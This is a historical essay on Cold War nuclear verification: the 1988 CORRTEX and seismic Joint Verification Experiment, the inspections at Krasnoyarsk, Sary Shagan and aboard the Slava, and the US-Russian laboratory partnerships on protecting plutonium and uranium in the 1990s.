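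The two governments were negotiating how to verify the 150-kiloton limit. Washington wanted to measure the larger Soviet tests at the test site with CORRTEX, the crushed-cable method. According to *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988), a talk that argued for much tighter limits, Washington insisted on this for every Soviet test above 50 kilotons. Moscow preferred seismometers thousands of kilometres away, which didn't require anyone to visit the test site. Trying both methods on the same two explosions would show how well their results agreed.

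The two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, settled the procedure in December 1987 and signed the agreement at the Moscow summit the following May. According to Soviet press reports translated by an American government service in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1988), a Soviet transport aircraft delivered measuring equipment to the United States on 14 June, and American equipment reached Semipalatinsk in July. Each explosion had to yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* reports that when a huge American military aircraft landed near the Soviet site, a local person asked, "Is this war?"

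The Americans fired their device, code-named Kearsarge, in Nevada on 17 August 1988. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, which had supplied it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Siegfried Hecker's Interview*, he recalls sitting in the control room with his fingers crossed, because he had invited the Russians to measure the explosion and the device might fail. The Soviet test, Shagan, followed on 14 September, 642 metres under the Kazakh steppe. The shaking threw a briefcase off a bench 4 kilometres away.

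Permission to measure one test did not extend to the next. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Test Held in Nevada Desert* reported that the United States fired another device at the same site 13 days after Kearsarge. Two Soviet scientists were still there but took no part in monitoring it.

### How a crushed cable gives a yield

A nuclear explosion underground turns the device and the nearest rock into a bubble of hot gas, which drives a shock wave outwards. For the first few milliseconds the pressure is so high that solid rock behaves like a fluid. A bigger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so anyone who can track the wave through those first milliseconds can work out the yield. Lamb (1988), in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*, sets out how CORRTEX does it:

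1. A crew drills a second hole beside the one that holds the device. For a test near 150 kilotons it goes down about 650 metres, slightly deeper than the device, and its lower end has to lie within about 10 metres of the device.
2. The crew lowers a coaxial cable into the second hole and surveys both holes with laser or gyroscopic instruments, to find out exactly how far the cable is from the device.
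3. A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable, one every 10 to 90 microseconds. Each pulse travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, reflects off the far end and comes back.
4. When the device explodes, its electromagnetic pulse reaches the recorder and marks the starting time. The shock wave then crushes the cable, first near the depth of the device and then further and further up. The pulses reflect off the crushed point, so they return sooner and sooner, and the recorder can locate that point to within about 5 centimetres.
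5. Analysts convert the length of the remaining cable into the radius of the shock wave and fit a formula to the result.

The conversion uses Pythagoras. If the cable hangs a distance *d* to the side of the device, and the shock wave has crushed it up to a height *x* above the device, the radius *R* is given by

R² = d² + x²

The formula for the yield came from Los Alamos, whose scientists had fitted it to earlier American tests. With *R* in metres, the time *t* in milliseconds and the yield *Y* in kilotons, it reads

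R = 6.29 Y^(1/3) (t / Y^(1/3))^0.475

which simplifies to R = 6.29 Y^0.175 t^0.475. The small exponent on the yield causes most of the trouble. One millisecond after a 150-kiloton explosion, the shock wave has travelled about 15.1 metres. After a 300-kiloton explosion it has travelled about 17.1 metres. Doubling the yield moves the wave only two metres further, so a mistake of a single metre in the survey changes the answer by about 50 kilotons.

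The formula also works only for a short time. For a 150-kiloton test, the useful period runs from about 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds, while the shock wave is between 11 and 24 metres out. Its position then depends little on the kind of rock, at least for the rocks at American test sites, though Lamb says that physicists did not understand well why. Further out, the properties of the particular rock matter more, and an analyst would need a detailed model of it. The visitors therefore had to get close to the explosion, and for a 10-kiloton test they would need to be within about 4 metres.

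Lamb points out that CORRTEX is no more direct than seismology, although officials in Washington called only CORRTEX a "direct" measurement. Both methods record how the ground moves and infer the yield from that, and both can go wrong if the analyst misjudges the rock.

Cable measurements can also be wrong because of what the host puts in the hole. The device sits in a metal canister with diagnostic equipment, sometimes 15 metres long. A long canister can produce a cylindrical shock wave, so that the cable senses only part of the energy. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that placing the device at one end of the canister can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. A government testing its own bomb knows the layout and can allow for it, but a visitor has to rely on the host's description or on rules that forbid layouts that distort the measurement.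 Lamb suggested limiting the length of the canister and the width of the hole, and giving visitors the right to examine rock samples and watch the crew lower the device and fill in the shaft.

### Keeping the design secret

These precautions conflict with secrecy, because everything that helps visitors check the measurement also brings them closer to the bomb. Lamb identified several ways CORRTEX could give away too much. Visitors would spend around ten weeks at the test site for each explosion and see the preparations. They would have to examine the outside of the canister, which for some experimental weapons could reveal sensitive design information. Their cable would also pick up the electromagnetic pulse, whose details carry information about the device's design and performance.

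The electromagnetic pulse was the most awkward of these, because CORRTEX needs the pulse's arrival time to start its clock. The American designers therefore built a recorder that avoids measuring the sensitive parts of the signal, and Lamb proposed that the United States require the same of any Soviet equipment in Nevada. He also suggested putting the recorders inside Faraday cages, metal enclosures that keep out stray electrical signals. The remedy for the canister was to agree in advance on what visitors could look at. A photograph from August 1988 shows Soviet and American specialists beside the Soviet test container before it went down the shaft.

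Hecker remembered this as an intellectual game. A clever visitor could use the cable to time certain events inside the explosion and learn something about the weapon, so each side had to work out what the other might learn from an apparently harmless instrument. The negotiators later argued over the size of the canister for the same reason.

The American visitors at Semipalatinsk brought their own cable and recorders, so they did not have to rely on a Soviet figure for the yield. They did have to trust the Soviet side about anything in the canister that they could not see from outside. The Soviet visitors in Nevada were in the same position. General Sergei Zelentsov, a Soviet participant in the talks, told *Pravda* that the talks would succeed "only under conditions of complete trust". The experiment required less trust than that, which is probably why two weapons establishments could agree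 to it.

### What the instruments showed

Van der Vink and Paine cite a *Washington Post* report that CORRTEX had measured the American test, Kearsarge, at about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140 kilotons, which the news agency TASS said was the planned yield. TASS ran the story under the headline "American Corrtex Registers American 'Violation'" and remarked that Soviet instruments had helped to clear Washington.

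The State Department replied that the test had conformed to the limit, and Paul Robinson, the chief American negotiator, said it was clearly below. He was very likely right. The American figures reached the public through a newspaper and the Soviet one through a state news agency that was arguing for seismic methods, so neither is ideal evidence, but they are consistent. If the true yield was 140 kilotons, CORRTEX overestimated it by 11 to 16 per cent, well within the 30 per cent error that the administration had claimed for it at Soviet sites. After years of treating high readings of Soviet tests as likely violations, American officials had to explain why a high reading of their own test was not one.

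The Soviet test gave a cleaner comparison. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström estimated its yield from seismic waves alone at 113 kilotons, very close to the figure from the instruments on site. The older American method would have given about 200 kilotons, a third above the limit, although the Americans had measured the test themselves and found it legal. By the formula for Semipalatinsk, an explosion of 113 kilotons has a body-wave magnitude of about 5.99. An analyst using the older method would have subtracted 0.2, the rock correction that the government had adopted in 1977, and then applied the Nevada formula.

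One explosion could not calibrate the whole test site, though. NORSAR (1989) found that the northeastern and southwestern parts of the main Soviet testing area differ by about 0.13 to 0.15 in magnitude for the same yield. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, a difference of that size changes an estimated yield by half or more. The solution was to use Lg waves instead. These travel through the Earth's crust, which guides them for thousands of kilometres across a continent, and they seemed much less sensitive to the difference between the two areas.

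The Norwegians could test this because Soviet scientists, among them Zelentsov and Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet team at Kearsarge, had just published the yields of many old tests. NORSAR had recordings of four of the larger ones:

| Date of Soviet test | Published yield (kilotons) | Body-wave magnitude | Lg magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 April 1971 | 90 | 5.94 | 5.86 |
| 30 November 1969 | 125 | 6.02 | 6.04 |
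| 10 December 1972 | 140 | 5.96 | 6.10 |
| 2 November 1972 | 165 | 6.16 | 6.12 |

The Lg magnitudes rise steadily with the published yields, but the body-wave magnitude is lower for the 140-kiloton test than for the 125-kiloton one. NORSAR called the agreement between Lg magnitudes and yields excellent, but said four tests were far too few for a firm conclusion.

The yields in the table were reported by the Soviet authors and not independently measured. The authors are unlikely to have invented the numbers one by one, because invented numbers would not match the seismograms recorded in Norway. But if they had multiplied every yield by the same factor, the points would still have fallen on a straight line. Only an explosion that an outsider had measured independently, such as Shagan, could rule that out. In June 1988 each government had also given the other data on five past tests. The Americans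 could check the Soviet data in the same way, by seeing whether one formula fitted those five yields and the Shagan yield they had measured themselves.

Scientists outside government could not make that comparison, because the United States refused to release either the five yields or the official yield of Shagan. It would have needed to publish these figures to convince the public that it could measure Soviet tests. According to Cochran's sworn account, Soviet deputy foreign minister Viktor Karpov said in 1989 that the Soviets had suggested publishing the data from the experiment and that the Americans had declined. Campaigners sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The Energy Department replied that the evidence of Soviet consent was hearsay, and that it could not disclose what it knew of the Soviet position because doing so would reveal confidential diplomacy. The case lapsed when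 the Soviet Union dissolved.

### The accusation fades and the treaty takes effect

In June 1988, two months before Kearsarge, William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, told Congress that the evidence for likely Soviet violations had grown stronger. Asked for the reasoning, he said the United States called violations likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This is a poor argument, because a large measurement error makes it just as hard to show that a test was illegal as to show that it was legal.

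Hecker's recollection suggests that many officials shared the suspicion. He said that American intelligence agencies generally believed the Russians had cheated, and he assumed that the Russians believed the same of the Americans. The agencies' view was less uniform than that, since some government scientists had long disagreed. But Hecker directed a weapons laboratory, so his recollection is good evidence of what the people around him assumed.

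In February 1990 the government's annual report to Congress dropped the word "likely". It said that "past evidence suggested" that a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, which van der Vink and Paine read as allowing that the evidence might have been faulty. The joint experiment probably contributed to the change. It did not directly show that any earlier test had been legal, but it gave American analysts a Soviet explosion of known size, and an official who repeated the old charge would now have had to reconcile it with his own government's measurement. The experiment was not the only cause, since a new president had also taken office and relations with Moscow had improved greatly.

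Meanwhile, negotiators in Geneva were using the experiment to write rules. Robinson led the American delegation, and Mikhailov was the Soviet delegation's scientific leader. Both governments had announced their conclusions before anyone could have analysed the results. On the day of the Shagan test, a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988) said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and not intrusive, and that Moscow should now accept its routine use. The next day, *Izvestiya* quoted the chief Soviet negotiator, Igor Palenykh, as saying that seismic measurement from a distance must play the leading role, although he also wanted to combine the two methods. He expected the joint examination of the data to begin a month later.

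The resulting protocols allowed on-site measurement. The Senate consented unanimously to ratification on 25 September 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came into force that December, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American teams never measured a Soviet explosion under the new rules. Hecker said the treaty was irrelevant by the time it was ratified, because events had moved so far beyond the details the negotiators were arguing about.

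He and his Soviet counterparts valued the experiment for the chance to talk to each other. In the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, Mikhailov calls talking with American nuclear physicists the experiment's main result, more important than any monitoring procedure. Those conversations led to the laboratory partnerships of the 1990s.

### Was CORRTEX a way to delay a test ban?

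Critics thought the Reagan administration liked CORRTEX because it was useless for policing a complete test ban. Somebody has to drill the second hole and install the cable weeks before the explosion, so the method cannot detect a secret test. A complete ban would depend largely on seismometers. In the critics' view, negotiators were spending years on cables instead of discussing an end to all tests.

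Van der Vink and Paine press this charge hard, as one would expect, since both wanted a ban and Paine worked for the NRDC. Their best evidence comes from Frank Gaffney, who opposed a test ban and had just left a senior post in the Pentagon. In September 1988 he wrote that officials who hoped to slow further limits on testing regarded the shortcomings of CORRTEX "as virtues", because time spent on methods irrelevant to a ban made it easier to resist demands for one. White House officials privately said much the same to *Scientific American*.

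The administration's treatment of seismic evidence supports the same conclusion. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected this while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory. In June 1988 it told a House committee that comparing such stations with CORRTEX would serve "no practical purpose", and that too little data existed to support the claims made for seismology. When Congress's technical advisers concluded that CORRTEX would be no great improvement on well-calibrated seismic methods, administration witnesses called their study flawed. The committee asked for evidence and received none, and its chairman said so in a foreword to the hearing record, which was an unprecedented step.

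There were nevertheless sound reasons to use CORRTEX. Its buried cable gave seismologists what they had lacked, a Soviet explosion whose yield was known without relying on a Soviet announcement. Keeping both methods also made sense, since a misleading canister can distort the cable's reading without affecting a distant seismometer, and unfamiliar rock can distort the seismic estimate without affecting the cable's.

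But this supports measuring a few explosions, enough to calibrate each part of the test site, and then relying mainly on seismometers. It does little to justify a cable beside every Soviet test above 50 kilotons. Lamb put the uncertainty of seismic estimates at a factor of 1.3 once the site was calibrated, the same figure the government claimed for CORRTEX there. Some officials may sincerely have thought the extra assurance worth the trouble, but by Gaffney's account, others favored CORRTEX because it was troublesome.

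Soviet motives are less clear. In public, Soviet officials described the experiment as a step towards a complete ban. One foreign ministry official told Paine in 1990 that after the moratorium had failed to move Washington, Soviet policy aimed mainly to avoid offending it, to protect talks on larger weapons cuts. Van der Vink and Paine also wonder whether Soviet weapons scientists welcomed CORRTEX for the reason Gaffney gave, because they too wanted to go on testing. They admit this is speculation, but the weapons scientists on both sides did have a common interest in further testing. That interest is relevant to their accounts of how well they got on.

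### The Krasnoyarsk radar and the Sary Shagan lasers

While the governments negotiated, Velikhov and Cochran used the success of the seismic stations to open other secret sites to visitors. These visits were less formal than the joint experiment and concerned accusations against the Soviet Union. The two men brought members of Congress and reporters from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, so that people other than the scientists could report what was there.

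In 1987, American visitors went to see a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because a radar covering the interior could guide interceptors. The Soviet government said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for scientific work in space. The visitors noticed how badly it was built. Gennady Gerasimov, presenting a Soviet television programme in 1988, reported the Americans as saying that an American in charge of such a building site would probably lose his job.

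The visitors could see where the radar stood and that it was unfinished. Because they could not watch it operate, they had to judge its purpose from the builders' statements and what an expert could infer from the structure. The purpose mattered less than the Soviet side hoped, because the treaty restricted the radar's location, which was not in doubt.

After the visit, the United States continued to call the radar a violation and refused to conclude a treaty on long-range weapons while it stood. In September 1988, Gorbachev offered to turn the site into an international centre for peaceful space research. According to von Hippel and colleagues, the decision to tear down the radar came about three years after the visit. Opening the site therefore made the Soviet government look less secretive but not innocent, and may have made the radar harder to defend at home.

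The Pentagon's annual survey of Soviet forces had carried an ominous artist's drawing of a laser installation at Sary Shagan, a missile defence test site in Kazakhstan, and American officials claimed that the installation could attack satellites. In 1987 Velikhov proposed opening it to visitors, but he did not get permission until 1989. That July, Cochran brought a group that included von Hippel, and they found that the American claim was wrong.

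Inside the buildings the group found a set of ruby lasers with a combined output of about 100 watts and a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser. At the time the United States was testing a laser of about a megawatt in New Mexico, 50 times as powerful as the Soviet carbon dioxide laser. One expert called the Soviet lasers "toys" when the group returned home and showed its photographs to specialists from American weapons laboratories.

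The visitors seem to have taken the exact power ratings largely on their hosts' word, since the accounts describe people inspecting and photographing the lasers but don't mention anyone measuring a beam. But a laser thousands of times more powerful than this kind of ruby laser needs a far larger power supply and cooling system, and the weapons experts who saw the pictures knew what to look for. These experts were not friends of Velikhov and had no reason to do him a favour. Nobody could establish from one visit whether the Soviet Union had a stronger laser somewhere else, or had removed equipment during the two years it kept the visitors waiting. The drawing had shown only particular buildings, and the inspection refuted the claim about those buildings.

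### A warhead in the Black Sea

The most technical of these exercises took place in July 1989 aboard the Soviet cruiser *Slava*, off Yalta. The Soviet government wanted the coming treaty on long-range nuclear weapons to cover ship-launched nuclear cruise missiles. The American government objected that nobody could tell a nuclear-armed cruise missile from a conventional one. Velikhov got Gorbachev's permission to test that claim on a real warhead, although Yuli Khariton, the scientist who had led development of the Soviet bomb, opposed it.

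The Americans, led by the physicist Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland, looked for gamma rays. Each isotope of uranium and plutonium gives off gamma rays of particular energies, so a detector that sorts the rays by energy records a pattern of peaks that shows which isotopes are present. Fetter's team used a crystal of very pure germanium, which can distinguish similar energies but works only when cold, so they cooled it with liquid nitrogen. On the cruiser, the detector picked up gamma rays from both the uranium and the plutonium in the warhead while it was inside its launcher. The crew also opened the launcher to show the tip of the missile.

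One drawback of the method is that a detailed gamma-ray spectrum contains clues to a warhead's materials and construction. This may be why Khariton objected, and later instruments had to hide those clues. The method also requires inspectors to board the ship.

Soviet scientists demonstrated that they could detect a warhead without boarding the ship carrying it. Weapons plutonium contains some plutonium-240, whose nuclei occasionally split on their own and release neutrons. Few other things on a ship emit neutrons, which pass through steel fairly easily. A group from the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow had built a large neutron counter filled with helium-3, a rare form of helium that readily absorbs neutrons, and mounted it in a helicopter.

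The helicopter flew past the cruiser at a distance of 30 metres in less than two minutes. For most of that time the counter recorded little beyond the natural background. As it came level with the missile, the count rose to a peak eight standard deviations above the background. Random variation almost never produces a peak even half that high. The Soviet team reported detecting the warhead from as far away as 70 metres. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so at 70 metres the counter would have received less than a fifth of the neutrons it did at 30, even if the air had absorbed none. A helicopter that far out would have to fly more slowly, or hover, to collect as clear a signal.

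The Americans took the gamma-ray measurements with their own detector, so they did not need Soviet assurances that the launcher contained plutonium and uranium. They relied on a Soviet crew and instrument for the helicopter results, though these were easy to believe because there was a warhead on the ship. They also had to trust that the missile was typical, since their hosts had chosen both the ship and the weapon. The experiment showed that inspectors can find a warhead that nobody is trying to hide. A navy that wanted to cheat could shield its warheads, so a search that found nothing would be much weaker evidence than the gamma-ray peak measured off Yalta.

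One of the Kurchatov scientists told von Hippel that his group had already flown the detector past American warships in a helicopter and could estimate how many nuclear warheads the ships carried. Von Hippel doubted that the US Navy would let a Soviet helicopter come so close. Somebody later showed him photographs of American sailors waving at it. The photographs confirmed that the helicopter had flown close to the ships, but von Hippel still had only the scientist's word for what the detector had measured.

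The two governments did not write any such inspection into the treaty. In June 1990 they agreed that each would make a political promise, without verification, to deploy no more than 880 nuclear cruise missiles at sea.

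## The weapons laboratories become partners, 1991–2005

Max Fowler of Los Alamos and Alexander Pavlovskii of Arzamas-16 knew each other's work for 17 years before they met. Arzamas-16, now called Sarov, was the secret city where Soviet scientists designed their first atomic bomb. Both men used high explosives to make extremely strong magnetic fields. Their acquaintance helped bring about the first contracts between American and Russian weapons laboratories in 1992. Two years later the laboratories began working together to protect plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials used to make nuclear bombs. The Americans who took part mostly credit personal trust for what they achieved. Congress's auditors, who checked the programme repeatedly, found that Russia often would not let the Americans into the buildings they were paying to protect.

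### Copying a rival's generator

Physicists call the device that both men worked on a flux compression generator. A metal tube has a magnetic field inside it and high explosive around it. The explosion crushes the tube so quickly that the field has little time to leak out through the metal, so it crowds into a shrinking space. If none of it escaped, the field strength *B* would grow from its starting value *B0* as the radius shrank from *r0* to *r*:

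B = B0 (r0 / r)²

Crushing the tube to a tenth of its radius would make the field 100 times stronger. In 1960 Fowler's group reported fields of 10 to 15 megagauss, at least 20 million times as strong as the Earth's, and proposed using them for controlled fusion.

Fowler tells the story in Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a round-table discussion among Los Alamos staff with no Russian participants. He first saw Pavlovskii's name in 1965, on four of the eight Soviet abstracts submitted to a conference on such fields. The Soviet authorities did not let the authors attend, and the same thing happened in 1979. The two men met in Novosibirsk in 1982. Pavlovskii supposedly worked at a civilian institute in Moscow, and Fowler learned only in 1989 that he came from a secret weapons city.

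In the early 1980s the US Air Force was so impressed by the performance Pavlovskii had published for one of his generators that it asked Los Alamos to build a copy. The work cost almost $300,000. When a Los Alamos speaker presented the results at a conference in 1983, Pavlovskii was in the audience and began asking awkward questions. Fowler interrupted and admitted that Los Alamos had copied the generator to see whether it performed as well as Pavlovskii had said. The copy did better than the published figures by one measure and slightly worse by another, and the worse result interested Fowler more.

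Fowler does not say whether he suspected that the copy fell short because Pavlovskii had exaggerated or because Los Alamos had made mistakes in building it. But Los Alamos now knew from its own tests, without having to trust Pavlovskii, that he had published a real design that did roughly what he claimed. Pavlovskii later asked why the Americans had not just ordered a generator. In June 1989 his colleagues offered to sell them one, and he sent Fowler a letter suggesting a joint programme. Fowler took the letter back to Los Alamos but had no way to reply.

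John Shaner, a shock-wave physicist at Los Alamos, had judged his Soviet counterparts in the same way, from 30 years of published papers. He said that meeting them in the late 1980s was like meeting old colleagues. But decades of good papers show only that a physicist measures carefully and is honest about what he publishes, not whether his laboratory can account for its plutonium or whether his government will let a visitor check.

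### Who gave permission

The Soviets were the first to invite the other side into their weapons laboratories. In August 1990 Shaner and three colleagues from Livermore visited Chelyabinsk-70, the second Soviet weapons laboratory, where their hosts gave them a list of 13 subjects for joint work. That October Viktor Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet team at the 1988 test in Nevada, took American test-ban negotiators to Arzamas-16. He told them that arranging the visit had taken two discussions with Gorbachev's deputy. Yuli Khariton, who had opposed showing the Americans a warhead in the Black Sea the year before, greeted them by saying, "I've been waiting forty years for this."

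Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos, was eager to go. In his interview for the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he recalls asking the Energy Department, which owns the laboratory, from 1990 onwards without success. He thought its officials had more to lose from a mistake than to gain from a good idea. They worried that scientists would get ahead of the diplomats, and that Congress would ask why people who could design a nuclear weapon were travelling around a hostile country. At that stage Hecker mainly wanted to find out what was in the Soviet weapons complex, and he had no grand plan beyond that. American intelligence had spent a great deal of money studying the complex and had learned little.

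The White House asked for a plan in late 1990, and Shaner drafted one that began with visits by laboratory directors and ended with joint experiments. Officials were busy with the Gulf War, and Los Alamos heard nothing for about nine months. In September 1991, weeks after the failed coup against Gorbachev, scientists from Arzamas-16 came to the Moscow apartment where Irv Lindemuth of Los Alamos was staying. They brought a proposal for joint fusion research, signed by their director, with a blank for Hecker's signature. Lindemuth told them he did not know whether his government was ready for this.

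Officials in Washington changed their minds once they began to fear that impoverished Soviet bomb designers might leave for countries such as Iran and Iraq. On 16 December 1991, days before the Soviet Union dissolved, Energy Secretary James Watkins asked his laboratory directors how to stop them. Hecker replied that the directors of the Soviet laboratories must have ideas and suggested going to ask them, and Watkins told him to do it. The heads of the two Russian laboratories, Belugin of Arzamas-16 and Nechai of Chelyabinsk-70, came to the United States in February 1992. Hecker and John Nuckolls, the director of Livermore, flew to Russia later that month.

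Hecker later asked Mikhailov how he had got the Americans into two secret cities so quickly, in a country that was falling apart. Mikhailov said he had gone straight to President Yeltsin and explained why the visit was necessary, and Yeltsin had agreed. Mikhailov became minister of atomic energy a few days after the Americans left.

Mikhailov wrote a book called *I Am a Hawk*. Hecker found him arrogant and fiercely nationalist, and thought this let him open the laboratories, because no communist could plausibly accuse him of being soft on the Americans. Hecker compares him to a Republican president making deals with Moscow.

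A hawk's approval counts for more than a dove's because hawks usually refuse and doves rarely do. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a sceptical general in Moscow thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an American visit is safe. A dove would approve 95 per cent of safe visits and 85 per cent of dangerous ones, so a dove's approval raises the general's estimate only to 53 per cent. A hawk would approve 50 per cent of safe visits and 5 per cent of dangerous ones, so a hawk's approval raises the estimate to 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 91 per cent.

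A hawk's approval is less convincing if he has something else to gain. Mikhailov's ministry employed about a million people when Russian workers often went unpaid, and over dinner at the end of the visit he complained about the lack of American money. A general who knew that had some reason to discount his approval. Hecker probably had similar credibility in Washington, because it was harder to call the head of a bomb laboratory naive than the environmentalists who had gone to Kazakhstan in 1986.

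### Contracts and magnetic fields

The visitors and their hosts drafted an agreement at Chelyabinsk-70 covering scientific experiments, nuclear safety and the control of nuclear materials. Watkins approved the science almost at once, but everything else had to go through the committees that ran the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which Congress had set aside defence money to help the former Soviet Union secure and destroy its weapons. Joint science became the foundation for the security work that followed, as participants often say, but they started with it partly because it was all Watkins would allow at first.

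The Russians were not ready to discuss materials either. During the visit Hecker asked how they would find out within a couple of hours whether all their plutonium was still there, and nobody answered.

When Hecker urged Belugin and his colleagues to apply to a new centre that the United States, the European Union and Japan were setting up to fund former weapons scientists, Belugin was very negative. They said they did not mind sharing sensitive matters with the Americans but would not want to share them with a wider group. Hecker took this as a sign of trust. It may also have been prudence, because Los Alamos scientists already knew how to build a hydrogen bomb and could learn less from an accidental disclosure than scientists who did not.

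In June 1992 Belugin told Steve Younger, who led the visiting Los Alamos team, that Americans only talked, and that this would be their last visit unless something came of it. By the end of the week the two sides had chosen six topics, and in October they signed the first contracts. Los Alamos paid $100,000 for a test of a very large generator at Arzamas-16 and another $100,000 for five of Pavlovskii's generators, which the two teams would fire in New Mexico. The five cost about a third of what Los Alamos had spent on its copy a decade earlier.

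The Energy Department did not want weapons money going to Russia, so Hecker used his laboratory's own research fund. Younger and Shaner arranged to pay the Russians only when they delivered the work. Los Alamos did not track how the Russians spent the money and had little need to, because it could inspect the work.

Pavlovskii died in February 1993, before either experiment, but the collaboration continued, which suggests that it did not rest on his friendship with Fowler alone. A few weeks after his death, the Americans visited his grave at Arzamas-16 and attended a banquet, where Younger sat next to Yuri Trutnev, a leading bomb designer. Trutnev doubted the enterprise and expected the Americans to buy Russian technology and leave. The two men argued all evening and came away with the idea of proceeding in small steps, so that each side could see whether the other had kept its word before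 going further.

In September 1993 the two teams fired the large generator at Arzamas-16, a column about three metres tall, with American instruments attached. The next month eight Russians came to Los Alamos, where the teams measured how strong a magnetic field a high-temperature superconductor can withstand at different temperatures before it stops superconducting. Roth (2016), in *The Era of U.S.-Russian Nuclear Cooperation*, reports that these two laboratories eventually produced more than 400 research papers from "lab-to-lab" cooperation, meaning work that the weapons laboratories arranged directly with each other.

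### Keeping track of plutonium

The Soviet Union had produced up to 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 200 tonnes of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a bomb takes about 25 kilograms of the uranium or 8 kilograms of the plutonium. The Soviet government had guarded its stock by keeping it in closed cities, watching the workers and punishing offenders severely. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a review by the congressional auditors now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that these methods no longer worked because outsiders could visit the closed cities, organised crime was growing, and some nuclear workers had gone months without pay.

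Soviet plants had kept records mainly to show that they had met production targets, so the records were poorly suited to detecting theft. Some managers put surplus material aside to cover a future shortfall and then lost track of it. When the auditors visited an institute at Obninsk, its staff were still counting 70,000 to 80,000 small discs of uranium and plutonium fuel. At the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, they toured a site that held several hundred kilograms of weapons-usable material and had one unarmed guard in the building. An institute official was with them, but nobody asked for their identification.

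Specialists call the remedy material protection, control and accounting. Protection keeps thieves out and material in, with fences, sensors, strong doors and guards, and with radiation detectors at the exits. Control limits who can handle the material and how. A site might issue badges, require two people to be present whenever a vault is open, and put seals on containers that show whether anyone has opened them. Accounting means measuring the stock regularly and comparing it with the records:

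missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Measurements are imperfect, so the answer is rarely exactly zero. Analysts look for a loss too large to be measurement error, or for small losses that recur. Soviet plants often skipped part of the measurement and assumed a standard loss for material stuck in pipes, so a thief could take small amounts over time without being noticed. In 1992 an employee of Russia's Luch institute stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in 20 to 25 portions of about 60 to 75 grams each. The authorities caught the thief on the way to Moscow.

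### A weekend of telephone calls

The Pentagon was already paying for a government-to-government programme to improve the security of Russia's nuclear material, but it was going badly. In March 1994 American officials proposed demonstration projects at two plants that made highly enriched uranium fuel, and Mikhailov's ministry refused because the material was too sensitive. In April a congressional committee questioned Charles Curtis, a new under secretary at the Energy Department, about reported thefts. Thomas Cochran of the NRDC, the group behind the 1986 seismic stations, had pushed for the hearing. The next day Hecker brought Curtis a plan for the laboratories to do the work themselves, and Curtis promised about $2 million. Younger then telephoned Radi Il'kaev, a senior scientist at Arzamas-16, and the Russians agreed after a weekend of calls.

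Hecker went to Arzamas-16 in June to sign the contracts. On an outing to a nearby convent, he asked Belugin how he knew that nobody was carrying plutonium out in a lunchbox. Belugin said it could not happen, because a thief would face grave consequences. Hecker kept pressing, and Belugin finally said, "It's a problem." Hecker had first raised the subject more than two years earlier. Belugin probably would not have admitted this to an American he had just met, or in a formal negotiation.

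GAO's figures show how much faster the laboratories moved:

| | Lab-to-lab programme | Government-to-government programme |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Fiscal years 1994–95 | Fiscal years 1991–95 |
| Countries | Russia | Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus |
| Budget | $17.1 million | $63.5 million |
| Spent | $14.3 million (84%) | $3.8 million (6%) |
| Results by January 1996 | Better controls at five facilities | No project finished |

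Pentagon officials objected to how GAO portrayed the relative success of the two programmes, which they said complemented each other. They had a point, because GAO had earlier found that work under the wider Nunn–Lugar programme was worth almost double the recorded spending, though doubling the figure here would still leave most of the money unspent. The Pentagon's programme also had to buy American goods wherever possible and required the right to audit, while the laboratories could buy Russian equipment and pay Russian workers.

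The laboratories' request was also easier to grant than the Pentagon's. The Pentagon had asked to enter working fuel plants, while the laboratories' first project at Arzamas-16 demonstrated how computers, cameras and seals could work together. The project had no immediate effect on the security of any weapons material. In any case, most of the laboratories' budget came from the Pentagon's programme.

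The history of one project counts against trust as the main explanation. Ron Augustson and Mark Mullen of Los Alamos had been meeting Il'kaev and two of his colleagues since 1992 under the Pentagon's programme, to design a store for material from dismantled warheads. They got on well, and Mullen once sketched an accounting system for them on a paper napkin, but the project stalled at the end of 1993. Under the laboratories' rules, many of the same people had a demonstration running at Arzamas-16 by early 1995, so the difference probably lay in the rules and the money. Their friendship still saved time, because they had already worked out what to build.

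### What the auditors found

The Energy Department took over both programmes in fiscal year 1996 and expected to finish in seven years for $400 million. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) reports that the department had spent $481 million by the autumn of 1999. By then it had also found far more buildings that needed work.

| Sector | Buildings needing security systems | Systems installed by February 2000 |
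|---|---|---|
| Russian civilian sites | 104 | 59 |
| Russian naval sites | 29 | 15 |
| Russian nuclear weapons complex | 171 | 11 |
| Other former Soviet states | 28 | 28 |

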